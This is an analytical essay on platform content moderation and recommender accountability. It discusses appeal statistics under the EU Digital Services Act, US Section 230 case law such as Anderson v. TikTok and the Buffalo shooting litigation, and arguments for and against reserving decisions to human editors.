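Reviewers may also leave errors uncorrected for reasons other than trust in the software. Kennedy and colleagues cite research for the European Commission in which people overseeing an algorithm made the correct decision only about half the time, mainly because they were trying to serve their organisation's goals. That research concerned discrimination, so the figure can't be applied to moderation, but moderators could easily have the same motive. A reviewer whose manager wants fewer hoaxes before an election may remove the brown-water post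 even if she suspects it is true. Giving her more time wouldn't help much, but rewarding her for correcting the software might.

Kennedy and colleagues' own paper briefly states a position and reports no new experiment. They worry mainly that small failures of oversight can build on one another. In a feed, a reviewer might accept the software's mistaken labelling of a few genuine warnings as hoaxes. If engineers then train the next model on her decisions, it will flag more genuine warnings as hoaxes, and the next reviewer will see more suggestions that look like established practice. This is a plausible risk for Meta, which has trained its LLMs partly on past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals.

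### What reversals on appeal measure

Appeals are the main public evidence of how often services get decisions wrong. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets users complain to the service and then go to an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals for the first two years. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up the large services' own reports for the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other services, and reports on its work in its *Transparency Report* (2026).

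| Who decided | Period | Decisions | Went against the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services themselves (European Commission) | First two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Services themselves (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| TikTok alone (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 15.4 million | 46% |
| YouTube alone (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 7.0 million | 10% |
| All independent bodies (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
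| Appeals Centre, after seeing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre, all decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |

TikTok reversed nearly half of the decisions that people appealed, and YouTube reversed a tenth. These shares don't measure how often each platform is wrong overall, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right.

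Suppose a service removes a million posts and 90,000 of the removals are mistakes, an error rate of 9%. If 30% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 3% of everyone else does, the service gets 27,000 justified appeals and 27,300 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse about half of the appealed decisions. If the service then adds a one-tap appeal button that raises the appeal rate for correct removals to 10% and leaves the rate for mistaken ones unchanged, the reversal rate falls to 23%, although the service is as accurate as before.

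A similar effect may explain part of YouTube's low reversal rate. Maynard found that in the same six months YouTube suspended people about 1.5 million times for making clearly unfounded complaints, far more than any other service. Either YouTube gets an unusual number of weak complaints, or it is unusually quick to call complaints weak. The reversal rate can't show which is true, because YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded and which decisions to reverse.

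The decision on appeal can also be wrong. Having people review all 45.3 million complaints would take about 480 full-time reviewers at 30 seconds per complaint, or about 4,800 at five minutes. A service that spends only 30 seconds on each will probably miss more of its own mistakes and report a lower reversal rate, so a bad appeals process can make its original decisions look better.

Independent reviewers have less reason to protect the service, but their figures also need careful reading. In 72% of its decisions, the Appeals Centre never saw the content. When a service doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre can rule in the user's favour by default, as it did in most disputes over suspended accounts. These defaults account for the difference between 59% and 88%, and similar ones may explain much of the 85% in Maynard's figures. They show that services often fail to cooperate,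 but they aren't evidence that anyone misjudged a post.

Even the 59% comes from a small and unusual group of cases. Maynard counted about one dispute taken to an independent body for every 3,000 complaints that services decided. Many of the Appeals Centre's cases are about posts that someone reported and the service left up. The centre disagreed with the service in 63% of those cases and in 52% of cases about removed posts. Its decisions took 65 days on average.

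None of these figures separates human decisions from automated ones. They also largely miss demotions, which authors often can't detect. The Appeals Centre began accepting disputes about demoted posts only in March 2026.

A company could measure accuracy by drawing a random sample of all its decisions, including decisions to leave a post alone, and having outside experts judge the posts without seeing the original decisions. If human reviewers, an LLM, and reviewers working with the LLM all judged the same sample, the company could compare their mistakes for each rule and language. It could also count how many people each mistake affected, so that wrongly hiding a warning to a whole town would count for more than wrongly hiding a joke.

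## Who answers for what a recommender promotes or hides

Suppose a service removes the brown-water post because a language model mislabeled it as a hoax, and a hurried reviewer confirms the removal. Accountability means somebody has to explain the decision, correct it and bear the consequences, including legal liability. Four parties might owe some of these duties to the woman who wrote the post, or to somebody it harmed.

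| Party | What it can explain | What it can correct | Usual consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | What she saw and why she wrote about it | Her own words | A lawsuit, if the post is unlawful |
| Platform | The rules, scores and people that affected the post | The post's reach, and the rule or weight behind it | Lawsuits, fines, lost users |
| Supplier of the model | How the model generally behaves | The model, for every customer | Mostly those in its contract with the platform |
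| Reviewer | Her own decision | That decision, if her employer allows it | Discipline or dismissal |

The author answers for her words, but she may also pay for reach she didn't choose. If she had falsely written that a named engineer poisoned the water, he could have sued her for defamation, and courts tend to award more when more people have seen the statement. She wrote for 400 followers, but the ranker might have shown her post to 50,000 people.

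A company that supplies AI to a platform is further removed from users than the platform is. Meta has used Google's Gemini for moderation, but a user whose post Gemini misclassifies has no contract with Google covering the mistake. A new EU directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim against the maker of a defective component. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help someone whose only loss is their audience.

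A reviewer who confirms a removal can explain why she did so, but probably not why the model flagged the post. Only the platform can trace the whole decision and change what caused it, so most of the law concerns the platform. American courts have mainly considered whether platforms are liable, while the European Union has set detailed rules requiring them to explain their decisions and correct mistakes.

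### Section 230 and the choice to publish

In 1995, a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a user's defamatory post because it screened some of what users wrote. Under that reasoning, a service that removed nothing would have been safer from liability. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under its main provision, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another provision protects services that restrict objectionable material in good faith.

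The engineer can therefore sue the woman but generally not the platform, even if he has told the platform that her post is false. She usually can't sue the platform for removing the post either. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) quotes an earlier ruling that the law protects "all publication decisions, whether to edit, to remove, or to post". Section 230 doesn't require a platform to explain any of those decisions.

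Courts agree that this covers hosting a post. They disagree about whether it also covers choosing the people who will see it.

### From Force to Anderson

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had delivered Hamas's posts to people likely to be interested in them. The federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected Facebook. It reasoned that arranging other people's content doesn't make a company the creator of that content, even if users never went looking for it. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed in part. He thought Facebook did more than publish when it suggested friends and groups, because it was building networks of people.

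In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what they recommend, but didn't decide. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks, said that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. On the same day, in a related case about Twitter, the Court held that running a recommendation algorithm that treated terrorist content like any other did not amount to aiding a terrorist attack. The Court left the Section 230 question open because the Gonzalez family's claims were so similar that they seemed likely to fail anyway.

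A year later, another appeals court ruled against a platform. TikTok had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. The video encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok knew about the challenge and kept recommending it to children.

In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had described curated feeds as the platforms' own expression. Section 230 protects a service only against claims over information provided by someone else. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a recommendation is TikTok's expression under the First Amendment, it is also TikTok's own speech under Section 230, so the statute doesn't protect it. The court limited this reasoning to recommendations that users hadn't asked for. If Nylah Anderson had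 found the video by searching, TikTok might have counted as a host of other people's videos.

The ruling allowed the lawsuit to continue and did not find TikTok liable for her death. The judges relied on TikTok's concession that its algorithm, as the complaint described it, was like the ones in *Moody*, so they didn't have to examine how the feed worked. They acknowledged that their decision might conflict with those of several other appeals courts.

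Both opponents and supporters of the result criticized the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Eric Goldman, a law professor, titled his post on the decision *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. Tom McBrien of the Electronic Privacy Information Center liked the result but questioned the court's First Amendment reasoning (McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*).

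Judge Paul Matey, who agreed with only part of the decision, thought Section 230 protected TikTok from liability for hosting the videos, but not for recommending them to children once it knew they could be deadly. This resembles the older rule that booksellers could be liable for a book if they knew what was in it.

A knowledge rule seems fair when children have died, but platforms also receive complaints that are false or self-serving. If the council complains that the brown-water post is defamatory, a platform that might have to pay for being wrong has good reason to hide the post and little reason to investigate the water.

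### Whether platforms are having it both ways

Platforms argue that selecting content for their feeds is their own speech when a state tries to control it, but that the content is someone else's when somebody sues them over a recommendation. Justice Clarence Thomas complained in 2024 that platforms are "fully responsible for their websites when it results in constitutional protections" but disclaim responsibility when it could make them liable.

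The best reply to *Anderson* is that if platforms lost Section 230 protection by making editorial choices, the statute would fail in the very situation it was written for. Congress passed it because the court in *Prodigy* had held a service responsible for a user's words after the service made such choices. The New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, used this argument to reject *Anderson* in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case arising from a racist mass shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo. The majority warned that the Third Circuit's approach in *Anderson* would make platforms liable for every defamatory post their algorithms recommend. Since almost every post in a ranked feed is a recommendation, very little of the protection would be left.

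The two positions are also logically compatible. A newspaper editor who puts a reader's letter on the front page can truthfully say that she chose the placement but the reader wrote the words. Under ordinary law she may have to answer for both. Congress exempted online services from answering for their users' words, without having to deny that the services choose where those words appear. *M.P. v. Meta*, a 2025 federal appeals decision about the murder of nine Black people at a church in Charleston, also compares a ranked feed to a front page.

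This rebuts the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that platforms should be immune from liability for choosing what to recommend. In Nylah Anderson's case, the alleged fault was partly that TikTok showed a choking video to a ten-year-old. The people who made the video hadn't chosen her as a viewer, so if TikTok isn't responsible for that choice, nobody is.

The judges in the Buffalo case thought the platforms would win however a court classified the feed, which they called a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition. In their view, Section 230 protects the platform if the recommended posts are other people's content, and the First Amendment protects it if the recommendation is the platform's own speech. But treating the recommendation as the platform's own speech would not by itself defeat a claim, since a newspaper can lose a libel case over its own articles. A court would have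 to ask what the platform did, what it knew and what kind of harm followed before deciding whether the First Amendment barred the claim.

Mike Masnick expects the platforms to win on those questions too. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026), he argues that a recommendation is an opinion, that the First Amendment protects opinions, and that removing Section 230 would therefore only make platforms spend more to win. Meta could afford that, but a small forum could not. His point about cost is persuasive. His point about opinions fits a defamation case better than the case against TikTok, because Nylah's mother was complaining that TikTok gave a dangerous video to a child, not that the recommendation was false.

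The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) summarises a compromise the institute proposed to New York's highest court. Platforms would keep their immunity for recommendations unless they contributed materially to the illegality by doing more than amplifying speech. They could still be liable for harmful design and engineering decisions that are separable from publishing. A camera filter that displays a driver's speed would fall outside the immunity, as an appeals court held in a case against Snap, because Snap made the filter and the alleged danger didn't depend on what anyone posted. X's reply weight is harder to place because, although an engineer sets it, it only affects which posts get more readers.

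### How liability could discourage human editing

*Anderson* could also affect whether companies want people to make these decisions. According to the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak*, the ruling means that a feed with a stronger claim to First Amendment protection has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230.

Suppose a platform has an editor choose the third post in every user's feed, while a ranker that responds only to users' behaviour chooses the others. The editor's choice is plainly the company's own expression. Under *Anderson*, the company might have to defend that choice in court but keep its immunity for the other posts, so its lawyers would have a reason to get rid of the editor. Under *Force* and *M.P.*, her choice is traditional publishing work, and the company has the same protection whether she or the ranker makes it.

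The difference also matters for California's law on feeds for minors. Judge Davila treated TikTok's feed as a reflection of each user's interests, not as TikTok's message. If he is right, TikTok loses its First Amendment argument against California, but the reasoning in *Anderson* no longer shows that its recommendations are its own speech. TikTok would then have a better defence if another bereaved parent sued.

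### Suing over design

Many plaintiffs now avoid the question by suing over how an app works instead of what it shows. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards Kaley, a 20-year-old who blamed her worsening mental health on a social media addiction that began in childhood. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that half of the award was punitive and that Meta was responsible for 70% of the total.

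ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay. The judge refused the companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July. Meta argued that Kaley was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's summary in *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

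Meta has a point, since endless scrolling keeps people on a platform only if there are posts to see. But courts still need a way to separate a platform's design from its content, and one useful test is whether the company could fix the problem without checking anybody's posts. It could stop sending children notifications at 2 a.m. without knowing what they were about, but it would have to identify choking videos to stop recommending them. The Ninth Circuit uses a similar test, under which Section 230 bars a claim if the duty behind it would require the platform to monitor users' posts.

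Ranking weights fall between these examples. A company can cut the reply weight from 5 to 1 without reading a single post, which makes the weight look like a design feature. But the cut would change which posts appear in millions of feeds, and choosing what people see is a publisher's job. If a plaintiff said that the reply weight had filled her feed with hostility, the company would probably raise the full Section 230 argument against her.

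Individuals, school districts and states have brought a large group of federal cases over young people's use of social media. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some claims about particular features but let others continue, some only "for now". Meta appealed immediately, before trial. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal because Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument early must therefore normally wait until the case is over to appeal. The judges didn't decide whether the statute covers the claims.

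The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) indicates the scale of the litigation. If each of those cases produced Kaley's award, the total would be $14.4 billion. This estimate is very crude, because many cases will fail or settle and the claims differ, but it explains why companies care about when they can appeal.

Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that smaller services will have to pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 would eventually defeat, and may delete users' posts to avoid them (Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). The risk is real, though trial judges can still dismiss weak cases at the start. Letting cases proceed also has a benefit, because an American plaintiff can usually get a company's internal documents only after her case survives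 that early stage. For most people harmed by a recommendation, a lawsuit is the only way to make the company explain it, so a company with a right to avoid the lawsuit would not have to explain.

### The Buffalo decision

The Buffalo gunman killed ten Black people in 2022. Survivors and victims' families sued social media companies, saying they had designed addictive products that fed him racist content. The appeals judges who rejected *Anderson* dismissed the cases three to two, and the families took them to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. The questions listed in that court's *Case Issue Statements* (2026) include whether social media platforms are products under product liability law.

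On 23 November 2026, the court ruled for the companies four to three, but mostly on different grounds. For Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, the majority held that the families had not adequately alleged that design decisions caused the attack, because the gunman's actions were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how the platforms worked. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, notes that the three dissenters thought the families had shown enough for the case to continue and pointed to the gunman's diary, in which he called himself an addict.

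New York's highest court upheld the dismissal under Section 230 for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan. According to Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, it did so because the families had never specified those services' addictive features. The families had also accepted that Discord, Twitch and 4chan don't use algorithms to recommend content. So the court still hasn't decided whether Section 230 protects a recommendation.

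Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote. She agreed with the dissenters that the families had properly alleged the companies designed addictive products, and she had little doubt that a young user could connect a platform's design to her own mental health. But she wouldn't extend that reasoning to harm a user did to others after long planning. The majority limited its conclusion in a footnote to cases like this one, where the features allegedly harmed the gunman and not the plaintiffs directly. A case like Kaley's therefore remains possible in New York.

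Whatever happens to Section 230, plaintiffs will struggle to prove causation in most claims about ranking. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts made people colder towards the other party on average, but they could not show how the posts affected any one participant. A plaintiff has to prove what a feed did to one person, whose family, school and history could also explain the harm. Kaley could at least describe her own use and symptoms. Someone who claims that years of ranking made her town's politics nastier would have almost no chance of proving it.

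### Reasons and appeals in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also protects platforms from liability for users' posts, but only until they know a post is illegal, and then they must act quickly. Recommending a post doesn't by itself end this protection. In a 2021 case about YouTube, decided under the earlier version of the rule, the EU's Court of Justice held that suggesting videos based on users' preferences doesn't show that a platform knows about specific illegal videos.

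What the DSA adds is a procedure. Under Article 17, a service that restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the service's rules must give the author a specific statement of reasons. This covers demotion as well as removal. The notice to the woman would have to tell her:

- what the service did to the post, and where relevant for how long and in which countries
- the facts behind the decision, and whether somebody had reported the post
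- whether software detected the post or helped make the decision
- which law or rule the service applied, and why
- how to challenge the decision

She would learn that software was involved, but not necessarily which model it was or why it wrongly classified her post about her tap water as a hoax. She could tell from "Automated detection, harmful misinformation" which rule to dispute, but not that the photograph was the problem.

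Article 20 then gives her at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform can make its first decision entirely automatically, but under Article 20(6) it can't leave complaints to software alone, and suitably qualified employees must supervise how it decides them. This is the closest the DSA comes to requiring a person to decide what happens to a post, and it applies only after the post has lost most of its potential readers.

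The wording doesn't specify how thorough the supervision must be, so a platform could have an LLM recommend an outcome and give a reviewer a few seconds to confirm it.

If the platform refuses to reverse its decision, the user can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The body charges the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body should normally decide within 90 days. The platform must take part in good faith, but the body's decision isn't binding, and the user can still go to court. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints and dispute bodies, but they must still give reasons for their decisions.

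### What the DSA requires of ranking

All these rights apply only when the platform has restricted a post for breaking a law or a rule. If the brown-water post simply gets a low score, the woman has no right to an explanation. The gap that Leerssen identified in his definition of demotion therefore has legal consequences. A platform may owe people reasons if it discounts their posts about public health because it considers them risky under its rules, but it owes them nothing individually if it lowers the reply weight, even though the result is much the same.

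Ranking is instead subject to general disclosure. Under Article 27, platforms must state in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform could probably comply by writing that it considers whom a reader follows, what she has liked and how recent a post is. She wouldn't learn from this that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. She could learn that from the weights X published, but not why one post was fortieth in her feed on Monday.

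Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict her interests or behaviour. A list of the most popular posts in the country would do, so this version needn't be chronological or the default. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, took Meta to court over the option, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to make it easier to reach in the Netherlands and to stop returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. The option gives a reader some control over her own feed, but the woman can't use it to find out what happened to her post in other people's feeds.

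Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how their systems could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. They must do this every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, which can include changing the recommender. This is the only part of the DSA that clearly covers both promotion and suppression. For example, the assessment should cover a classifier that often hides genuine health warnings as well as a ranker that often spreads false ones.

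However, the platform writes its own assessment. Independent auditors check it, and the European Commission can act on it and fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A resident who read a false post about the water can't demand that the platform change its ranker, but she can complain to her national regulator, which then decides what to do.

### A hearing in advance for news media

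News organisations get more protection than the woman does. Under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, a media outlet can declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent and subject to recognised editorial standards. It must also declare that it doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must give the outlet its reasons before restricting its content for breaking the platform's rules, and normally allow it 24 hours to reply.

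If the town's newspaper publishes the same photograph as the woman, the platform has to warn the newspaper and wait before hiding it, but it can hide the woman's post at once and explain afterwards. For a post that gets most of its views on the first day, a hearing in advance is far more useful than an appeal. The rule's exceptions include illegal content and steps a platform takes under its DSA duties on systemic risk or the protection of children. A platform that hid the photograph as a risk to public health might argue that it owed the newspaper no warning.

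The newspaper gets the privilege because it has an editor who already answers for what it publishes. That makes some sense, but a resident who photographs her own tap gets less protection than a reporter who copies the picture a day later. The rule also lets platforms decide, at least at first, who counts as the press. Like Article 17, it doesn't apply when a story merely ranks low.

### Enforcement

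The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. It did not concern ranking. These breaches are easier to prove than a badly managed risk, because an investigator can look at the archive and see what is missing.

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram's appeals did not let users explain themselves or supply evidence. If that is right, the woman could have appealed but couldn't have told Meta that three neighbours had the same brown water. In January 2026, the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of its move to a recommender based on Grok. In February, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised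 recommender.

A preliminary finding is only an accusation, which the company can answer, but the TikTok case resembles Kaley's in Los Angeles. Both challenge the way an app keeps people watching, without disputing whether any particular video should have been there. Unlike Kaley, the Commission can act on a risk to millions of people without proving what happened to any one of them. But its fines go to the EU budget, and the people harmed get neither a payment nor an explanation from them.

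### People affected by a promotion

Suppose a platform's ranker shows 50,000 people a false post claiming that the woman faked her photograph. The table gives the position of individuals under the DSA.

| | Post restricted under a rule | Post ranked low by its ordinary score | Post promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reasons | Yes, for the author | No | No |
| Complaint to the platform | Yes | No | Only about leaving the post up, after someone has reported it |
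| Independent dispute body | Yes | No | The same |
| General description of the ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The woman can report the post as defamatory and challenge a refusal to remove it. If she wins, the platform removes the post, but it doesn't have to tell her why the post reached 50,000 people or tell those people that it was false. Readers who believed the post and people whose posts it displaced have no decision to appeal. If the post is misleading but lawful and within the platform's rules, reporting it achieves nothing.

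The imbalance is different in the United States, where the woman has no general right to reasons or an appeal when a platform removes her own post, and Section 230 will probably defeat her if she sues. People harmed by a promotion can at least use the argument in *Anderson*, and users harmed by a design can cite Kaley's verdict, although it is under appeal. But these claims may bring only money, years later, to people with serious injuries and good lawyers.

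Part of the European imbalance is hard to avoid. Removing a post is a single decision with an obvious person to notify, but no platform could explain every placement in every feed, and nobody has a right to a particular position in someone else's feed. If platforms had to give reasons for each placement, they would send huge numbers of automatic messages that nobody would read.

That excuse doesn't cover promotions that a person orders, such as TikTok's "heating" or the reported boost to Elon Musk's posts. These are few enough to record, and somebody can explain each one. The DSA requires platforms to label advertisements, but a video that staff promote without payment isn't an advertisement. A platform can mention in its terms that employees sometimes promote videos and not tell viewers which ones.

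Platforms can correct some automatic promotions too. A platform that removes the false post about the woman usually knows which accounts saw it, because it records views to train its ranker. It could show those 50,000 people a short correction in the same feed and a similar position. This would repair more of the damage than deleting a post most of them had already read. Neither Section 230 nor the DSA requires such a correction.

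## Arguments for and against reserving decisions to human editors

A law can make a platform explain its decisions and correct its mistakes while leaving every decision to software. The case for having a human editor make some of them needs a further argument, which has four premises:

1. Choosing what large numbers of people see has serious effects on them and on public debate.
2. Someone who can give reasons for such a choice, and take responsibility for it, should make it.
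3. When software makes the choice, there is no such person.
4. Human editors can make these choices well enough and fast enough.

If all four claims are true, services should reserve these choices for editors. Most writers on the subject defend only one or two of the claims, and several who think platforms have too much unaccountable power would still let software decide what happens to most posts.

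### Whether a single choice matters

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024) that platforms govern public debate because their design, ranking and moderation determine who gets attention. Benjamin Laufer and Helen Nissenbaum make the related point, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that almost anyone can now publish but few can count on an audience, so gatekeepers matter as much as they did when editors decided what to print.

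Laufer and Nissenbaum worry that ranking is displacing slower processes that people had good reason to trust. In their example, a woman believes Donald Trump won the 2020 election because he said so on Twitter and other people in her feed agreed. Her belief doesn't depend on any of the rules elections have for registering voters, counting votes and announcing the winner.

One objection to having editors decide on individual posts is that very few of these decisions have serious effects. In the feed experiments, weeks of altered ranking changed people's attitudes only modestly, so moving one post must usually have almost no effect. The larger effects come from weights and rules that push millions of posts in the same direction. That would be a reason to put people in charge of the rules and leave individual posts to software.

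But averages hide the rare posts that matter a great deal. Nylah Anderson died after TikTok recommended a choking video to her, and a resident who sees the brown-water post may stop drinking from her tap. The premise is true of some individual choices, though not most. This justifies reserving a few decisions for human editors, provided that the service can identify them before the post reaches its audience.

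### Reasons for a post and reasons for a system

Koene and colleagues want platforms to accept editorial responsibility and adopt a code of ethics, as journalists have. They contrast editors, who have traditionally acted as trustees and judged what the public needs, with platforms, which treat the public interest as whatever users demand.

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, argues that good results aren't enough to justify power. He asks what power is used for, how it is used, and whether its holder has a right to it. Suppose one person governs three others wisely, but nothing obliges him to. The three have no protection if he changes his mind, and no say in what counts as wise. Procedures that bind him give them some power over him.

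None of this requires an editor to decide on each post. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues that concentrating on single decisions is a mistake, because moderation on this scale is more than a sum of separate judgments. She says lawmakers and scholars picture moderation as a kind of court, in which moderators apply rules to one post after another and users appeal. That picture leads lawmakers to demand ever more rights of appeal, and she calls the result "accountability theatre". She wants regulators to look at the choices companies make before any particular case arises.

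An invented example shows the strength of her argument. Suppose an engineer lowers the threshold of a hoax classifier, which then wrongly hides 5,000 more posts a day. If 3% of the authors appeal and a careful editor upholds every appeal, the editor restores 150 posts. The other 4,850 stay hidden, and the classifier wrongly hides another 5,000 the next day. Someone who noticed the jump in hidden posts and reversed the change would prevent nearly all of these errors.

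The editor also can't tell from one appeal whether the threshold is wrong. The lower threshold may have caught 20,000 more real hoaxes, and somebody has to decide whether that was worth 5,000 mistakes. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) argues that because moderation will always involve errors, the useful questions are how many to accept and which kinds to prefer.

According to Ari Waldman's review in the law journal Jotwell, a draft of Douek's 2022 article proposed that companies employ people solely to argue for fair moderation and protect them from departments with other motives, such as sales. Companies would also open their data and submit to audits of the whole system. Waldman supports the approach but warns that it could also end up being for show, since a company can pass an audit by producing the right paperwork.

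Kate Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that scholars had been describing moderation as a complex system for two decades. More importantly, she argues that single decisions are part of the system, so nobody can understand it without them. She fears that treating the two approaches as rivals will undo protections that users' advocates fought for. She also objects to Douek's plan for a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation.

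Klonick is right that the two can work together. Appeals can show a company where to look if someone connects the appeals, which nobody did with the Colombian cartoon. People evidently want appeals too. Courthouse News reported that the Appeals Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. And if a platform tells the woman that it gets 92% of removals right across its whole system, she still doesn't know why it hid her photograph.

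Daphne Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, doubts that rules and procedures can ever make the governance of human behaviour fully predictable, which is a reason not to expect too much of either appeals or audits. Still, Douek's argument seriously weakens the case for human editors, because it suggests that most of the power over what people see lies in decisions that an editor working post by post would never review.

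### Whether automation leaves nobody responsible

A person may still be responsible for what a service shows when the selection is automated. Somebody at X chose 5 as the weight of a reply, and that person can explain the choice, change it and face criticism for it.

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) gives the best-known reason to doubt this. He argues that we can justly hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. With ordinary machines, we can usually assign responsibility this way. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

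Machines that learn after they leave the factory don't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The operator didn't tell it to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings in response to the people using it. Matthias argues that no one had enough control to be held responsible, and he calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap.

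Like the lift, a ranker learns from its users, so the person who set the reply weight couldn't have predicted that the brown-water post would come fortieth in a neighbour's feed on Monday. She can predict what usually happens, but Matthias thinks that isn't enough. Knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

This argument is convincing about a single placement but less so about a pattern of placements. A company that knows 3% of its lifts will strand people, and sells them anyway, has made a decision it can be asked to defend. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning buyers of the danger. Likewise, before a social media company gives replies more weight in everyone's rankings, it can test whether the change promotes angrier posts.

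The gap can also close over time. Nobody at the platform could have known on Monday that the classifier was hiding photographs of the town's water. By Thursday, 40 residents have complained, so somebody there could know, and that person can't plead ignorance if the company leaves the classifier running.

Matthias is mainly concerned that it is unjust to blame people for what they couldn't control. But accountability also includes duties to explain and repair, which a company can owe without being at fault. We can require it to restore a wrongly hidden post even if its engineers did nothing wrong.

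So the premise is too strong. Someone can still be accountable for an automated feed, even if no editor can explain why she ranked one post above another. The premise is more accurate for companies that divide the work among so many teams and suppliers that no one understands the whole system.

### What human editors can handle

Matthias argues against having an expert check everything a machine produces and take responsibility for it. He says people build such machines for situations where no expert is available, and that if every machine could have one, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

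That objection would defeat a proposal to check every post. The American Enterprise Institute's 2022 volume *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* mentions 720,000 hours of new video a day. Watching all of it once would take 120,000 people, each working six hours a day. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $5.3 billion a year, with no time included for checking facts. But a service doesn't need an expert for every post. In an earlier example, 140 reviewers could look at all the posts about to reach a large audience on a service with 100 million posts a day.

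Hiring more people can also leave each of them with less room for editorial judgment. According to an article in Lawfare, platforms replaced loose guidelines with exhaustive written rules because they were growing fast and wanted moderators to make fewer subjective decisions. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), describe moderators who follow rigid procedures under demanding quotas. They expect that giving these workers more cases would mainly produce more rubber-stamping. A company that needs 15,000 people to make consistent decisions has good reason to remove individual judgment, even though that judgment is an editor's advantage.

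York and McSherry defend a limited version of the premise, in which software flags posts and sets priorities while people interpret context, handle sensitive cases and decide appeals. Tarleton Gillespie (2020), in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, questions the assumption that scale makes automation inevitable. Even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, he writes, "it is not clear that we should". His challenge is fair, but it doesn't show that people could moderate content at that scale.

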